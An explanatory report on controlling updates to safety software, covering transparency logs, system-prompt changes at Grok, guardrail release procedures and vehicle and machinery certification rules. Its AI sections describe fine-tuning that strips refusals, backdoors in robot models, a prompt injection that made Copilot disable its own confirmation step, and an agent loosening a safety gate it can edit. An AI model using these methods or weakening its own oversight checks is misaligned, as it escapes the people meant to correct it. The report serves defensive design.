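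It is less clear which logs have witnesses. Google says third parties continually check the Pixel log. In June 2026, Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* and its counterpart for apps still described connecting the newer logs to a public network of witnesses as a plan. However, davek, who writes as one of the people behind the expansion, calls the log "independently witnessed". Until witnesses join, users of the newer logs have less protection against an operator that shows different users different histories.

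To check a Pixel phone's software, the owner connects the phone to a computer, reads out the software version and a hash that represents the system image, and runs a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". In this simple version, the hash comes from the phone's own software, so a malicious system could report the hash of a genuine image. Google offers a fuller procedure for owners who want more certainty.

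Occasional manual checks work against mass attacks but not against targeted ones. Suppose one owner in a thousand checks, at random. If an attacker sends a malicious software image to 5,000 phones, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one owner notices. With ten phones, the chance is only 1%. Somebody who wants to injure people at a particular plant needs to alter only one robot arm, so checks on safety layers have to be automatic.

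### Apple's Private Cloud Compute: no entry, no data

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It protects privacy rather than physical safety, but it is closer to what a safety layer needs because the user's device enforces the log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each server attests to its software. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches an entry in the public log can read it. The servers also refuse to run any code that was not on a signed list at start-up. This closes the gap that TRITON used, unless an attacker finds a flaw in that protection.

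A factory could copy this arrangement. A robot cell's control cabinet would power the arm's motors only after the arm had attested that it was running logged firmware and settings. If the cabinet checked only before each start, a network fault could delay production but would not cut the power in the middle of a movement.

Researchers can inspect Apple's software in a simulated server on a Mac. The tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also verify the log's consistency and download each release. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled programs.

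Apple's design still requires trust in Apple. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestation, which limits what users can be sure of. If Apple certified a false server, phones would accept its attestation. Apple partly addresses this by having an outside observer monitor the inspection of servers before they receive their certificates.

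Davek also objects that logging only cloud services is "security theater", because an attacker who controls the software on a user's device can make it connect to a different service. Davek is promoting a rival company's product, and the phrase is too harsh, since the log still protects users whose devices haven't been compromised. But davek is right that the check depends on the software on the user's device. In the factory, the control cabinet's software therefore needs the same protection as the arm's.

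In June 2026 Apple began to extend the system to Google's data centres, which use processors from other makers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple added an append-only record of every Google machine in the system and a requirement that components that could leak users' data have attestation from at least two independent vendors. Requiring a second vendor reduces the dependence on one company's keys. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

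### When detection comes too late

A log makes a bad update visible but does not stop it. The Bybit thieves changed the program of the exchange's wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a public, append-only record. Anyone could see the change as soon as it happened, but the thieves still took the money.

When the harm could not be undone, a log protects people only if somebody reads the entry before the update takes effect. The robot arm therefore has to reject any update that weakens its safety rules unless it comes with an inclusion proof, which shows that the update is in the log. The arm also has to count the waiting period from the time in the witnesses' signatures, not from a date the maker supplies. If a laboratory checks the log once a day, a two-week wait leaves it at least 13 days to object.

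The objection also has to reach the arm, but an attacker who controls the network could let the update through and block the cancellation. At the end of the two weeks, the arm should therefore fetch a fresh checkpoint, download the entries added since the update, and check them for a cancellation. If it can't get a fresh checkpoint, it should keep the old rules. This is practical for a maker that publishes a few dozen updates a year, whereas Google's app log is far too large for people to read entry by entry.

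### Does publishing the rules help attackers?

A rule can be published safely only if it still works when an attacker knows it. Someone who reads that a robot arm stops 1.2 m from a person can't use that to bring the arm closer. But if a payments assistant blocks emails that score above 0.8 for personal data, an attacker with a copy of the scoring model can reword an email until it scores 0.79 and gets through.

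Petrie and Aarne find the same difficulty in automatic checks that recognise forbidden AI training from its pattern of computation. Such checks are harder to fool while their details are secret, but the details are hard to keep from states, and some international agreements don't allow such secrecy. They suggest improving the check periodically and applying each new version to old usage records, so that a developer who fools the current version may still be caught by a later one.

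Publishing a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Machines without the repair are then easier to attack, and some owners wait years to install it, as with the Triconex controllers. A public list of which plants run which version would increase the risk. Serial numbers should go to the operators and the regulator, and the public log should give only totals.

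The maker can log the hash of a record immediately and publish the record later. Apple, for example, may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before it publishes the software. For a short settings file, the hash alone doesn't hide the contents. C has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone could compute the hash for each and see which matches. The maker therefore has to add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveal that number along with the record.

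Outsiders cannot object in time if the maker delays publishing an update, so delay suits only updates that tighten the safety rules. The device can itself confirm that such an update permits nothing new, and the maker can publish the details once most machines have installed it. Outsiders must be able to read an update that weakens the rules from the first day of the waiting period.

Petrie and Aarne describe a similar use of hashes for AI chips. A chip would store hashes of its memory contents at random moments, and the developer would keep the full contents. In a later audit, the developer would have to produce contents that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one state led to the next. An intermediate option is to give regulators access to the logs after a fixed delay, when the developer's methods are less of a trade secret.

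### Robots without an internet connection

Qin and colleagues reject both a single public log for robots and a central signing authority, partly because many sites have no internet connection and some don't want to disclose whose software they trust. These are strong arguments against requiring a device to contact a server before each installation. They are weaker against logs in general, because the proof that an update was logged can travel with it on a USB stick. A proof with twenty-one 32-byte hashes and five 64-byte signatures takes up 992 bytes, and the arm can check it offline without revealing what it is installing.

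An isolated arm still cannot receive a cancellation or a newer checkpoint on its own. Somebody has to bring it the latest log entries when the waiting period ends and collect its attestation before leaving. This is significant work for a small team, but only updates that weaken safety require the extra visit.

### Proving that nobody signed something else

An inclusion proof shows that a file is in the log, but it doesn't rule out that the same people signed another file and kept it private. This is the difficulty with AI chips under shared control, where a few states might secretly extend an old set of rules.

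A log can make secretly signed files useless without proving that none exist. If every robot arm rejects unlogged files, a secretly signed file has no effect until somebody logs it, and then everyone can see it. To be sure that the log contains no second settings file for a particular arm, a reader has to check every entry, because a plain hash tree gives no short proof of absence. A tree sorted by serial number can give one by showing that the arm's position holds only the known file.

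This works only on devices that check the log. Older arms that accept any valid signature will still install a secretly signed file, and so will devices with a cable port that bypasses the check. For those machines, outsiders cannot verify the keyholders' promise that they have signed nothing else.

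## What if the safety rules are inside an AI model, a prompt or a policy file?

A robot arm can check an update because its safety layer consists of files with hashes and signatures. Much of an AI assistant's safety behaviour is not stored in a separate file. A language model refuses to help build a weapon because training adjusted its weights, the billions of numbers that also produce its answers about cooking and arithmetic. Other behaviour comes from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

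Weights and prompts work through the model they are supposed to restrain, so they are not safety layers in the sense of the earlier sections. Separate filters and tool-permission policies can be independent of the model. A filter reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. A tool-permission policy sets which outside programs an assistant may use and within what limits, such as the daily cap in the payments assistant.

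| Where the behaviour is kept | Who can change it | How quickly | Can outsiders inspect a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; if the weights are public, anyone with a copy | Minutes to months of training | They can compare public weights number by number, but can't read a rule in them |
| System prompt | Staff of the company that runs the assistant | Minutes | Yes, if the company publishes the prompt it actually uses |
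| Separate filter | Staff of the same company | Minutes for written rules, longer for retraining | They can read published rules, but must test a filter that is itself a model |
| Tool-permission policy | An administrator, sometimes the user | Minutes | Yes, if it is published, and a solver can often compare two versions |

A system prompt is quick to change, but it doesn't enforce anything. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. A new sentence in the prompt can therefore have effects its writer didn't intend.

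Outsiders often can't read the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most advanced models. In November 2025 the institute reported the same about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs the model can write the prompt, so there is no single prompt to publish.

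### Grok: three prompt changes in five months

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also answers questions publicly on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions caused three public incidents.

In February, users found a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users see the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. His reported explanation doesn't include when the line was added, so it's unclear how long it was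 active.

The second change took effect on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts. The Decoder reports that the company restored the previous prompt, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok was answering normally again after a few hours. The statement doesn't name the person responsible or explain how they got around the review.

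xAI promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change; to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review; and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds the bot on X restored outdated instructions on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of each post it answered, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Grok then echoed any hatred already in a thread. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments on the instructions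 to find the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorised. Its May promise had been to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but this time old text returned through a code update. In the terms used earlier, it was an accidental rollback. A version number on the complete set of instructions, with a refusal to load anything older, might have stopped it.

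Publication didn't reveal the problem in advance either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the collection by hand, and he recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even automatic publication wouldn't prove that Grok is using the published prompt, as attestation does for the software on a device. To close that gap, Grok's servers would have to refuse any instructions whose hash is not in the public record.

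Soon afterwards xAI changed the prompts again. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. It had also looked up what Musk thought when asked for its own opinion. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement that it had adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. By November the published collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a function that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests from other companies' programs. xAI still listed the collection as public in September 2026, but it may again be incomplete.

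Grok's problems continued. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X was urgently investigating racist and hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' requests. The entry doesn't link the posts to a prompt change. A published prompt alone can't show why Grok wrote them, because the weights, the filters and the user's own words also affect the answer.

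### Further training as a weakening update

Developers and customers often train a finished model further, for instance to teach it a hospital's vocabulary. This changes the model's weights, and it can remove refusals because they depend on the same weights. Retraining is a weakening update if the model then helps with even one kind of harmful request that it used to refuse.

In 2023 researchers removed most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, reduced the number of examples to one. They trained each of 15 models with public weights, from six families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on a single, fairly mild request. They tested the models on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public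 weights, complied with 13% of the requests before the training and 93% after it. The model became more compliant in all 44 categories, although the training request belonged to only one.

This test measures whether a model complies, not whether its answer would help a criminal. The models were also fairly small, with up to about 20 billion weights. But people can retrain small models at home most easily, and a robot maker would most likely install one of that size on a machine.

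Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training is more durable than teaching a model to refuse. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted learning this knowledge when trained further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the subject. This works for knowledge that few people need, but no developer can remove everything that could help somebody write a threatening letter.

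A company that runs a model on its own servers is the update authority and can screen what customers train on. If the weights are public, anyone with a copy is the update authority for that copy. Threshold approval and waiting periods can't bind these people, although someone who substantially retrains a model may take on some of the developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. The maker of a robot or assistant can still design it to load only models the maker has approved.

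### What a signature on a model proves

To refuse such a model, the device needs a signature that covers all of it. A large model consists of many files, and replacing even a small one can change the model's behaviour. For example, one file usually contains the template that arranges the system prompt and the user's words into the model's input.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification in June 2025. The signer lists every file with its hash, signs the list, and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model. The signer can use a private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free service that links the signature to the signer's login and records it in a transparency log. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Signing remains voluntary, and a signature has no effect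 if the program that loads the model doesn't check it.

As with firmware, a valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed, not how the model behaves. Someone who removes a model's refusals can sign the altered model with their own key, so the device has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer.

### Testing in place of proof

Solvers can't compare two large sets of weights, so developers have to test both versions on the same requests, as with the judge that scores emails. The number of changed weights doesn't predict whether the model will still refuse, because a small adjustment can remove refusals and a large one can leave them intact. Developers also have to repeat each request, because a model can refuse once and comply the next time, so a single new failure may be due to chance.

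Testers need many more tests to show that failures are very rare. To be 95% sure that a model complies with fewer than one harmful request in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even then, the result holds only for requests like the ones they tried, and an attacker will look for others.

Someone who tampers with a model's training can also plant a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. Liu and colleagues describe how such a backdoor in a robot's model can stay dormant until the robot detects an ordinary-looking object or sign. The model then predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous movement, and the robot may store what happened as valid data for its next round of training.

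### Persona Guardrail: versions of a filter's rules

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. A language model reads each request and answer and decides whether to allow or block it. Its rules are four lists in ordinary language: requests to allow, requests to block, answers to allow and answers to block. The same model serves many assistants, each with its own lists.

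Such a list looks like a policy file, but its effect depends on how a model interprets it. The team measured this on its own benchmark, which covers assistants for office work, messaging, banking and travel:

| Rules given to the filter | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted purposes | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision of its wording | 4.7% | 3.6% |
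| The revised list and a list of prohibitions | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Only the list of prohibitions | 49.0% | 8.7% |

Nobody could have calculated these figures by reading the lists. Rewording halved the number of wrongly allowed messages. A list of prohibitions let through almost half of what it should have stopped, even though it sounds strict, and most of those messages were harmless requests outside the assistant's job. The gain from rewording may be somewhat overstated, because the team revised the list after studying the filter's mistakes on the benchmark, though the team also ran a check on separate examples. An update can also improve the average and still weaken the filter in places, since the revised list may allow a few messages that the old one blocked.

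Uber therefore treats each new set of lists as a release:

1. An engineer copies the current rules and edits the copy. The filter continues to enforce a fixed snapshot, which edits can't affect.
2. The team tests the new version on three collections: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. It has to reach set thresholds on all three, and examples that prompted the edit don't count.
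3. A person independently reviews the change.
4. The new version judges a sample of live traffic in "shadow mode", without affecting users, and the team studies where it disagrees with the current one.
5. The filter enforces the new version for a limited part of the traffic, and then for all of it. If results get worse, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old snapshot.

A separate program can propose edits based on past errors, but it can't approve them or change the rules in use or the correct answers in the tests.

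This procedure would probably have caught the July change to Grok. The same snapshot goes through every stage, so outdated text couldn't be added between testing and use, and shadow mode would have shown the new replies before the public saw them. The May change was different because somebody circumvented the review. To guard against that, the servers themselves would have to reject any snapshot without the reviewers' signatures.

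Shadow mode is also better at finding common errors than rare attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack that only the new rules would let through, a sample of 100,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. Restoring an old snapshot is a rollback, so permission to restore one needs as much protection as permission to release an update.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. They didn't measure how many harmful updates the release procedure has stopped. Their evaluation also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, instructions hidden in documents the assistant reads, and the assistant's use of tools before it answers. For an assistant that moves money, tool use is the most important of these omissions, so the filter can't replace a tool-permission policy.

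### Safe Personal RSI: a test before every prompt change

*Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) tests an update procedure for Kicker, a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but the experiments change only the assistant's instructions. The model's weights and the surrounding program stay fixed, and people wrote the proposed changes in advance.

The researchers deliberately chose two risky edits. An "autonomy" edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf and to report briefly that a task was done. A "stress" edit also told it to empty the inbox, share requested details from the mailbox and ask no further questions. The tests used 28 attacks, mostly manipulative emails, and one case in which the owner had permitted the disclosure. In one attack, the sender of a message claims that the owner will be reimbursed only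 if the assistant forwards a medical summary to an outside company.

The procedure works as follows:

1. It runs the current and the proposed instructions on 16 of the 29 cases, with variants that add urgency or claimed authority.
2. It repeats the cases that fail, to see whether the failure recurs.
3. It temporarily undoes parts of the edit to find the part responsible.
4. It tries up to two repairs, either by adding a standard clause or by having a language model rewrite the passage.
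5. It runs the result again and adopts it only if the worst category of violation stays below a limit and is no worse than before, and if the assistant remains useful enough. A confirmed leak of private data in certain cases blocks the update even after a repair.
6. If no version passes, the current instructions stay in use.

The last safety check in step 5 caught one failure that the first search had missed. The search had used up its allotted tests before it reached the health case in which the stress edit failed.

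To see what the edits would have done without a check, the researchers ran each version 140 times against the attacks. The table gives the share of runs with a violation:

| Model | Original instructions | Autonomy edit | Stress edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0% | 27.9% | 39.3% |

The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to install these edits. That count overstates its success, because the attempts repeat the same two edits and eight of the rejections were on GPT-5.6 Sol, which hardly misbehaved under either edit. Seven of those eight were for lack of usefulness. The only attempt that passed installed the autonomy edit on GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna later committed one violation in 140 runs with the edit, compared with none under the original instructions, and scored slightly lower for usefulness. The single violation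 may be chance, but there is no sign that the update was an improvement.

All 20 repairs with standard clauses failed. In a second study, repairs written by a language model did better. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of them reduced violations under the stress edit from 9 in 84 runs to none, and the assistant completed its task safely in all 87 runs instead of 78. A handwritten general rule about the owner's authority did just as well. If the 84 runs were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3.5% at 95% confidence. But they were 28 attacks repeated three times each, so the upper limit may be higher.

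The researchers also gave Qwen3-14B a repair developed on a smaller model. Under stronger attacks, violations fell from 58 to 15 in 84 runs. That is a large improvement, but an 18% violation rate under attack is still too high for an assistant that handles medical records.

*Safe Personal RSI* reports several weaknesses in its method. The limits for adoption are rules of thumb with no statistical guarantee. When the researchers built the benchmark, they already knew the 13 attacks that were kept out of the update procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol helped judge the violations and was also one of the models tested. Only one case checks whether the assistant still shares information when its owner has allowed it to, so the tests could easily miss excessive caution.

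A flaw that matters more for safety is that the adoption rule compares only the worst category of violation before and after an update. Suppose the current instructions score 0.08 for false reports and zero for privacy leaks. An update that scores 0.08 and 0.06 would pass, even though it introduces privacy leaks. Comparing every category separately would fix this but cause more false alarms, since some category will usually look slightly worse by chance.

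Another test found a missing check outside the prompt. An assistant with permission only to read mail asked to save a draft, and Kicker's software passed the request to the simulated mail service, which refused it. The software should have blocked the request before it got there, and prompt testing could not have fixed the missing check.

### A gate that the agent can edit

Each procedure is a gate that an update has to pass and that the assistant can't control. This separation may not last, because developers increasingly let AI agents write code and change their own instructions. In the June 2026 paper on self-modifying AI mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues argue that a gate the agent can edit is not a safety mechanism.

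One proposal sets two conditions for every change an agent makes to itself. The change must keep the agent at least as useful as before, and people must still be able to correct the agent afterwards. The second condition will sometimes block a change that would make the agent more successful at its task. If the agent selects changes for success and can also edit the gate that enforces these conditions, it will tend to loosen the gate whenever the gate blocks an improvement. This can happen without any hostility on the agent's part, because loosening the gate improves its results and the selection process keeps changes that do so.

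An outsider can exploit the same weakness. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden text in a software project could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before running commands. The attack worked because the setting that controlled this confirmation step was in a file the assistant could write to. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

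The case for protecting the gate rests on logic and on incidents like the one with Copilot, and the paper's own experiment adds little to it. In the experiment, small classifiers trained on artificial data each received the same correction. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in classifiers that had stopped training at a set limit and by 0.44 points in those that had continued. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, and the experiment contained no gate.

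A test that an agent can delete is still a useful quality check. Most bad updates are probably honest mistakes, such as a badly worded prompt, and the test will still catch these if the agent has no reason to delete it. But the test can't support a guarantee, because the agent may delete it when it would block something that the agent, or someone manipulating it, is trying to do.

Wang and colleagues suggest putting the gate into a monitor that nobody can change while the system runs, into hardware, or into an outside approval system. An agent that can't edit the gate could still remove a difficult test case, raise the permitted rate of violations or replace the model that judges the answers, so these need protection too. In the Kicker procedure, the assistant must not be able to change the 29 cases, the limits or the judge. People will need to update all of these from time to time, and each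 change needs the same strict approval as a change to the program that compares a robot arm's old and new rules.

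## What do certification rules require when safety software changes?

Makers can choose whether to follow the release procedures described so far, but for cars, machinery, medical devices and some AI systems, laws and standards prescribe part of the procedure. These products go on sale with a certificate or a declaration that they meet certain requirements, and an update can make that statement untrue.

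### What a certificate covers

A certificate confirms that a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration and use, met specific requirements when it was assessed. For the robot arm, the version means the firmware and the settings file. The configuration includes the scanner and the tool on the arm's wrist, and the use might be packing boxes beside people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s. The slower scanner firmware changes only one of these items, but the arm now needs a protective distance of 1.46 m. The assessor tested it at 1.2 m, so the arm no longer matches its certificate. The same would happen without any update if the plant let people ride scooters past the arm.

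A management-system certificate covers a company rather than a product. It confirms that the company has suitable procedures, for instance for testing and releasing updates. The assessor has examined how the company makes decisions, but not each individual decision.

Rules on updates differ in who judges whether a change matters, what triggers a new assessment, what the maker must record, and how it must protect the update channel.

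### Vehicles: an audited update system

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets the rules for changing the software afterwards. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in countries outside Europe. The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Its definition of an update includes a change of configuration parameters, so the rules apply to settings files as well as programs.

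The maker needs an authority to certify its software update management system and to approve the vehicle type. The management system is the set of procedures by which the maker prepares, tests and delivers updates. Its certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check at any time whether the maker still qualifies. To approve the vehicle type, the authority or a test service checks whether a sample vehicle matches the maker's documents. Existing vehicle approvals remain valid if the management certificate expires.

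*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, VCA, describes UN R156 as audit based, meaning that assessors study the management system and interview the people who run it. VCA names ISO 24089, a standard on software update engineering for road vehicles, as the closest match. The standard isn't compulsory, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises a proposal to map the regulation's requirements to it in the official guidance for assessors. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new approvals of whole vehicle types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers change approved characteristics by software after registration.

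The vehicle maker first judges whether each update matters. It must have a procedure for checking whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes functions compared with the approved vehicle, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to run safely. It must also consider whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle. If the update affects an approved system, the authority may carry out a new assessment.

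For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, the vehicles that will receive it, whether the maker asked for approval, and the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update. These records resemble the robot arm's audit record described earlier, but the maker keeps them and shows them to the authorities, with no duty to publish them.

UNECE requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates well enough to "reasonably" prevent manipulation and invalid updates. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique, so a carmaker can use Uptane, which has two repositories, or a simpler design with a single signing key if the authority accepts it. A companion regulation on cyber security, UN Regulation 155, lists the theft of a software provider's signing keys among the threats carmakers must consider.

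The regulation requires the maker to confirm that an update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target vehicle, which helps prevent incompatibilities between components. If a wireless update requires a skilled task afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control. After a failed wireless update, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation doesn't explicitly require rollback protection, so the maker has to make sure that attackers can't use this mechanism to restore an older version.

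### A steering update from start to finish

The authorities track approved software with an identifier called the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number), where X is the number of a UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so a car's approved steering software has an R79SWIN.

Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, follows a steering update through the process. Zastrow chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association. Suppose the update makes a lane-keeping function turn the wheel more forcefully in bends. With the requirements of Regulation 156 added, the process looks like this:

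1. The maker's engineers examine which systems the update affects, including any that depend on the steering. They find that the old steering tests no longer cover the changed car.
2. The maker records this finding and applies for an extension of the steering approval. The authority can ask for new tests.
3. The authority extends the approval. Certificate 00322 changes from extension 00 to extension 01, and the new documents list R79SWIN 0024 instead of 0023.
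4. The maker tells the approval authorities that software 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road.
5. The maker checks the update against the last known configuration of the target cars and makes the necessary information available to their owners. The car installs the update when it is in a safe state and has enough power.
6. At the next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check whether this software is authorised.

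The outcome depends on the engineers' initial assessment. If they conclude that the update affects nothing relevant to the approval, the maker records that conclusion and releases the update. The R79SWIN stays at 0023, because it changes only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. This is sensible for a corrected spelling on the dashboard, but if the engineers wrongly reached the same conclusion about a change in steering force, the authority might learn of it only at the next audit or after an accident.

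The RXSWIN is a label rather than a hash of the software, so two different files can have the same number, either because the maker considers the difference irrelevant or because somebody has altered one of them. The maker keeps the hashes or checksums in a register. UNECE requires makers to protect the number against unauthorised changes, but an inspector who reads only the number still relies on what the car reports about itself. Comparing the installed software's hash with the one in the register would be a stronger check, especially if protected hardware in the car signed the reported hash.

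### The 2026 amendments

The original regulation let makers declare software versions instead of storing an RXSWIN in the vehicle. The 01 series of amendments makes the identifier mandatory. According to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026), the amendments have been binding since 4 June 2026 on the countries that apply the regulation. In the November 2025 vote, 42 of the 43 countries present voted in favour and none voted against.

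Countries are still working out what the new rule means. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises one reading, under which a maker must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no software updates for the system. An attacker could still alter such a system's software, so the exception is safe only if the system refuses all updates.

The regulations for individual systems also need to mention the identifier. The *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add it to the rules for brakes, steering, automatic emergency braking and several other systems. Makers would have to give test services enough information about the hardware and software that influence performance. They could also apply for separate approvals for new cars and for cars already on the road, which may need different software. The responsible UN working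 party discussed the proposal in September 2026 and scheduled a revised version for its next session. In February, OICA had questioned whether repeating these provisions in each regulation adds anything, and warned of circular references between the rules.

A second dispute is over who audits the carmaker. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, and proposed requiring the same authority to do both. The argument for this is that the authority approving a car relies on the maker's judgement of later updates, so it should have examined how the maker makes that judgement. Britain objected in April that a management system covers a whole company, which may seek vehicle approvals in several countries. By August, Britain was drafting guidance that supported a single authority for the companion regulation on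 cyber security. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the industry associations want authorities to be able to agree to accept each other's certificates, and that a meeting on 3 September ended without consensus.

Japan has asked about access to the maker's software register, which the current procedure seems to give only to the authority that granted the approval. Authorities in other countries where the same cars drive might therefore be unable to compare an installed file with the register. The group's draft programme up to November 2029 also includes a possible classification of updates into categories. The categories are still undecided, so it isn't clear whether they would separate updates that weaken a safety function from those that strengthen it.

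### Industrial safety systems: analysis before the change

A car's safety functions also have to meet engineering standards, whether or not a change affects the vehicle's approval. One is ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (Talasila, 2026) uses a checklist to examine how an update under Regulation 156 affects the documents that ISO 26262 requires.

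IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety-related system. Under the 2010 edition, the process starts with a written request that describes the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it could affect. Engineers then examine how the change would affect safety, including whether they need to repeat the hazard analysis. Someone with the necessary authority uses this analysis to decide whether the change may go ahead. If the change has an impact on safety, the engineers return to the earliest development stage it affects and repeat the work from there.

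For the slower scanner firmware, the request would list late detection of a person as a hazard. Based on the analysis, the engineers would have to go back and correct the protective distance, then test again whether the arm stops in time. Changing the colour of the scanner's status light would probably take much less work, but the engineers would still have to establish that the change doesn't affect detection.

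This procedure is the most useful one here against honest mistakes, because it comes before the change and traces the effects from one part to another. It would reveal the dangerous combination of new firmware and old settings that a comparison of rules does not show.

The company that makes the change also writes the analysis, but IEC 61508 requires someone independent to assess functional safety. The degree of independence required depends on how much risk the function has to remove. Another person is enough for the lowest of four levels, while the highest requires a separate organisation. The standard covers attacks only briefly. If malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, it recommends analysing security threats and refers to other standards for the details. IEC 61508 is not itself a law, but customers, certifiers and regulators often ask for compliance with it.

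### Machinery in the EU: five years of software versions

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closer to addressing malicious updates. It covers machines such as the robot arm and replaces a 2006 directive. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January.

Its section "Protection against corruption" requires makers to identify safety-critical software and data and to protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in this software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. So if a technician lowers v_h, the assumed walking speed, the machine should collect evidence of the change even if the technician was allowed to open the settings file.

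The control system must also keep a log of interventions and of every version of safety software loaded after the machine goes on sale. These records must remain available for five years after each upload. They may be used only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety requirements. This provision gives workers and unions no right to see them.

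Five years is a short time to keep records for a robot arm that works for twenty. If somebody weakened the arm's settings in its third year and an accident happened in its tenth, the record of the change might be gone. The regulation also doesn't require a log in which outsiders can detect deletions, but a maker could provide one by publishing the hash of each entry.

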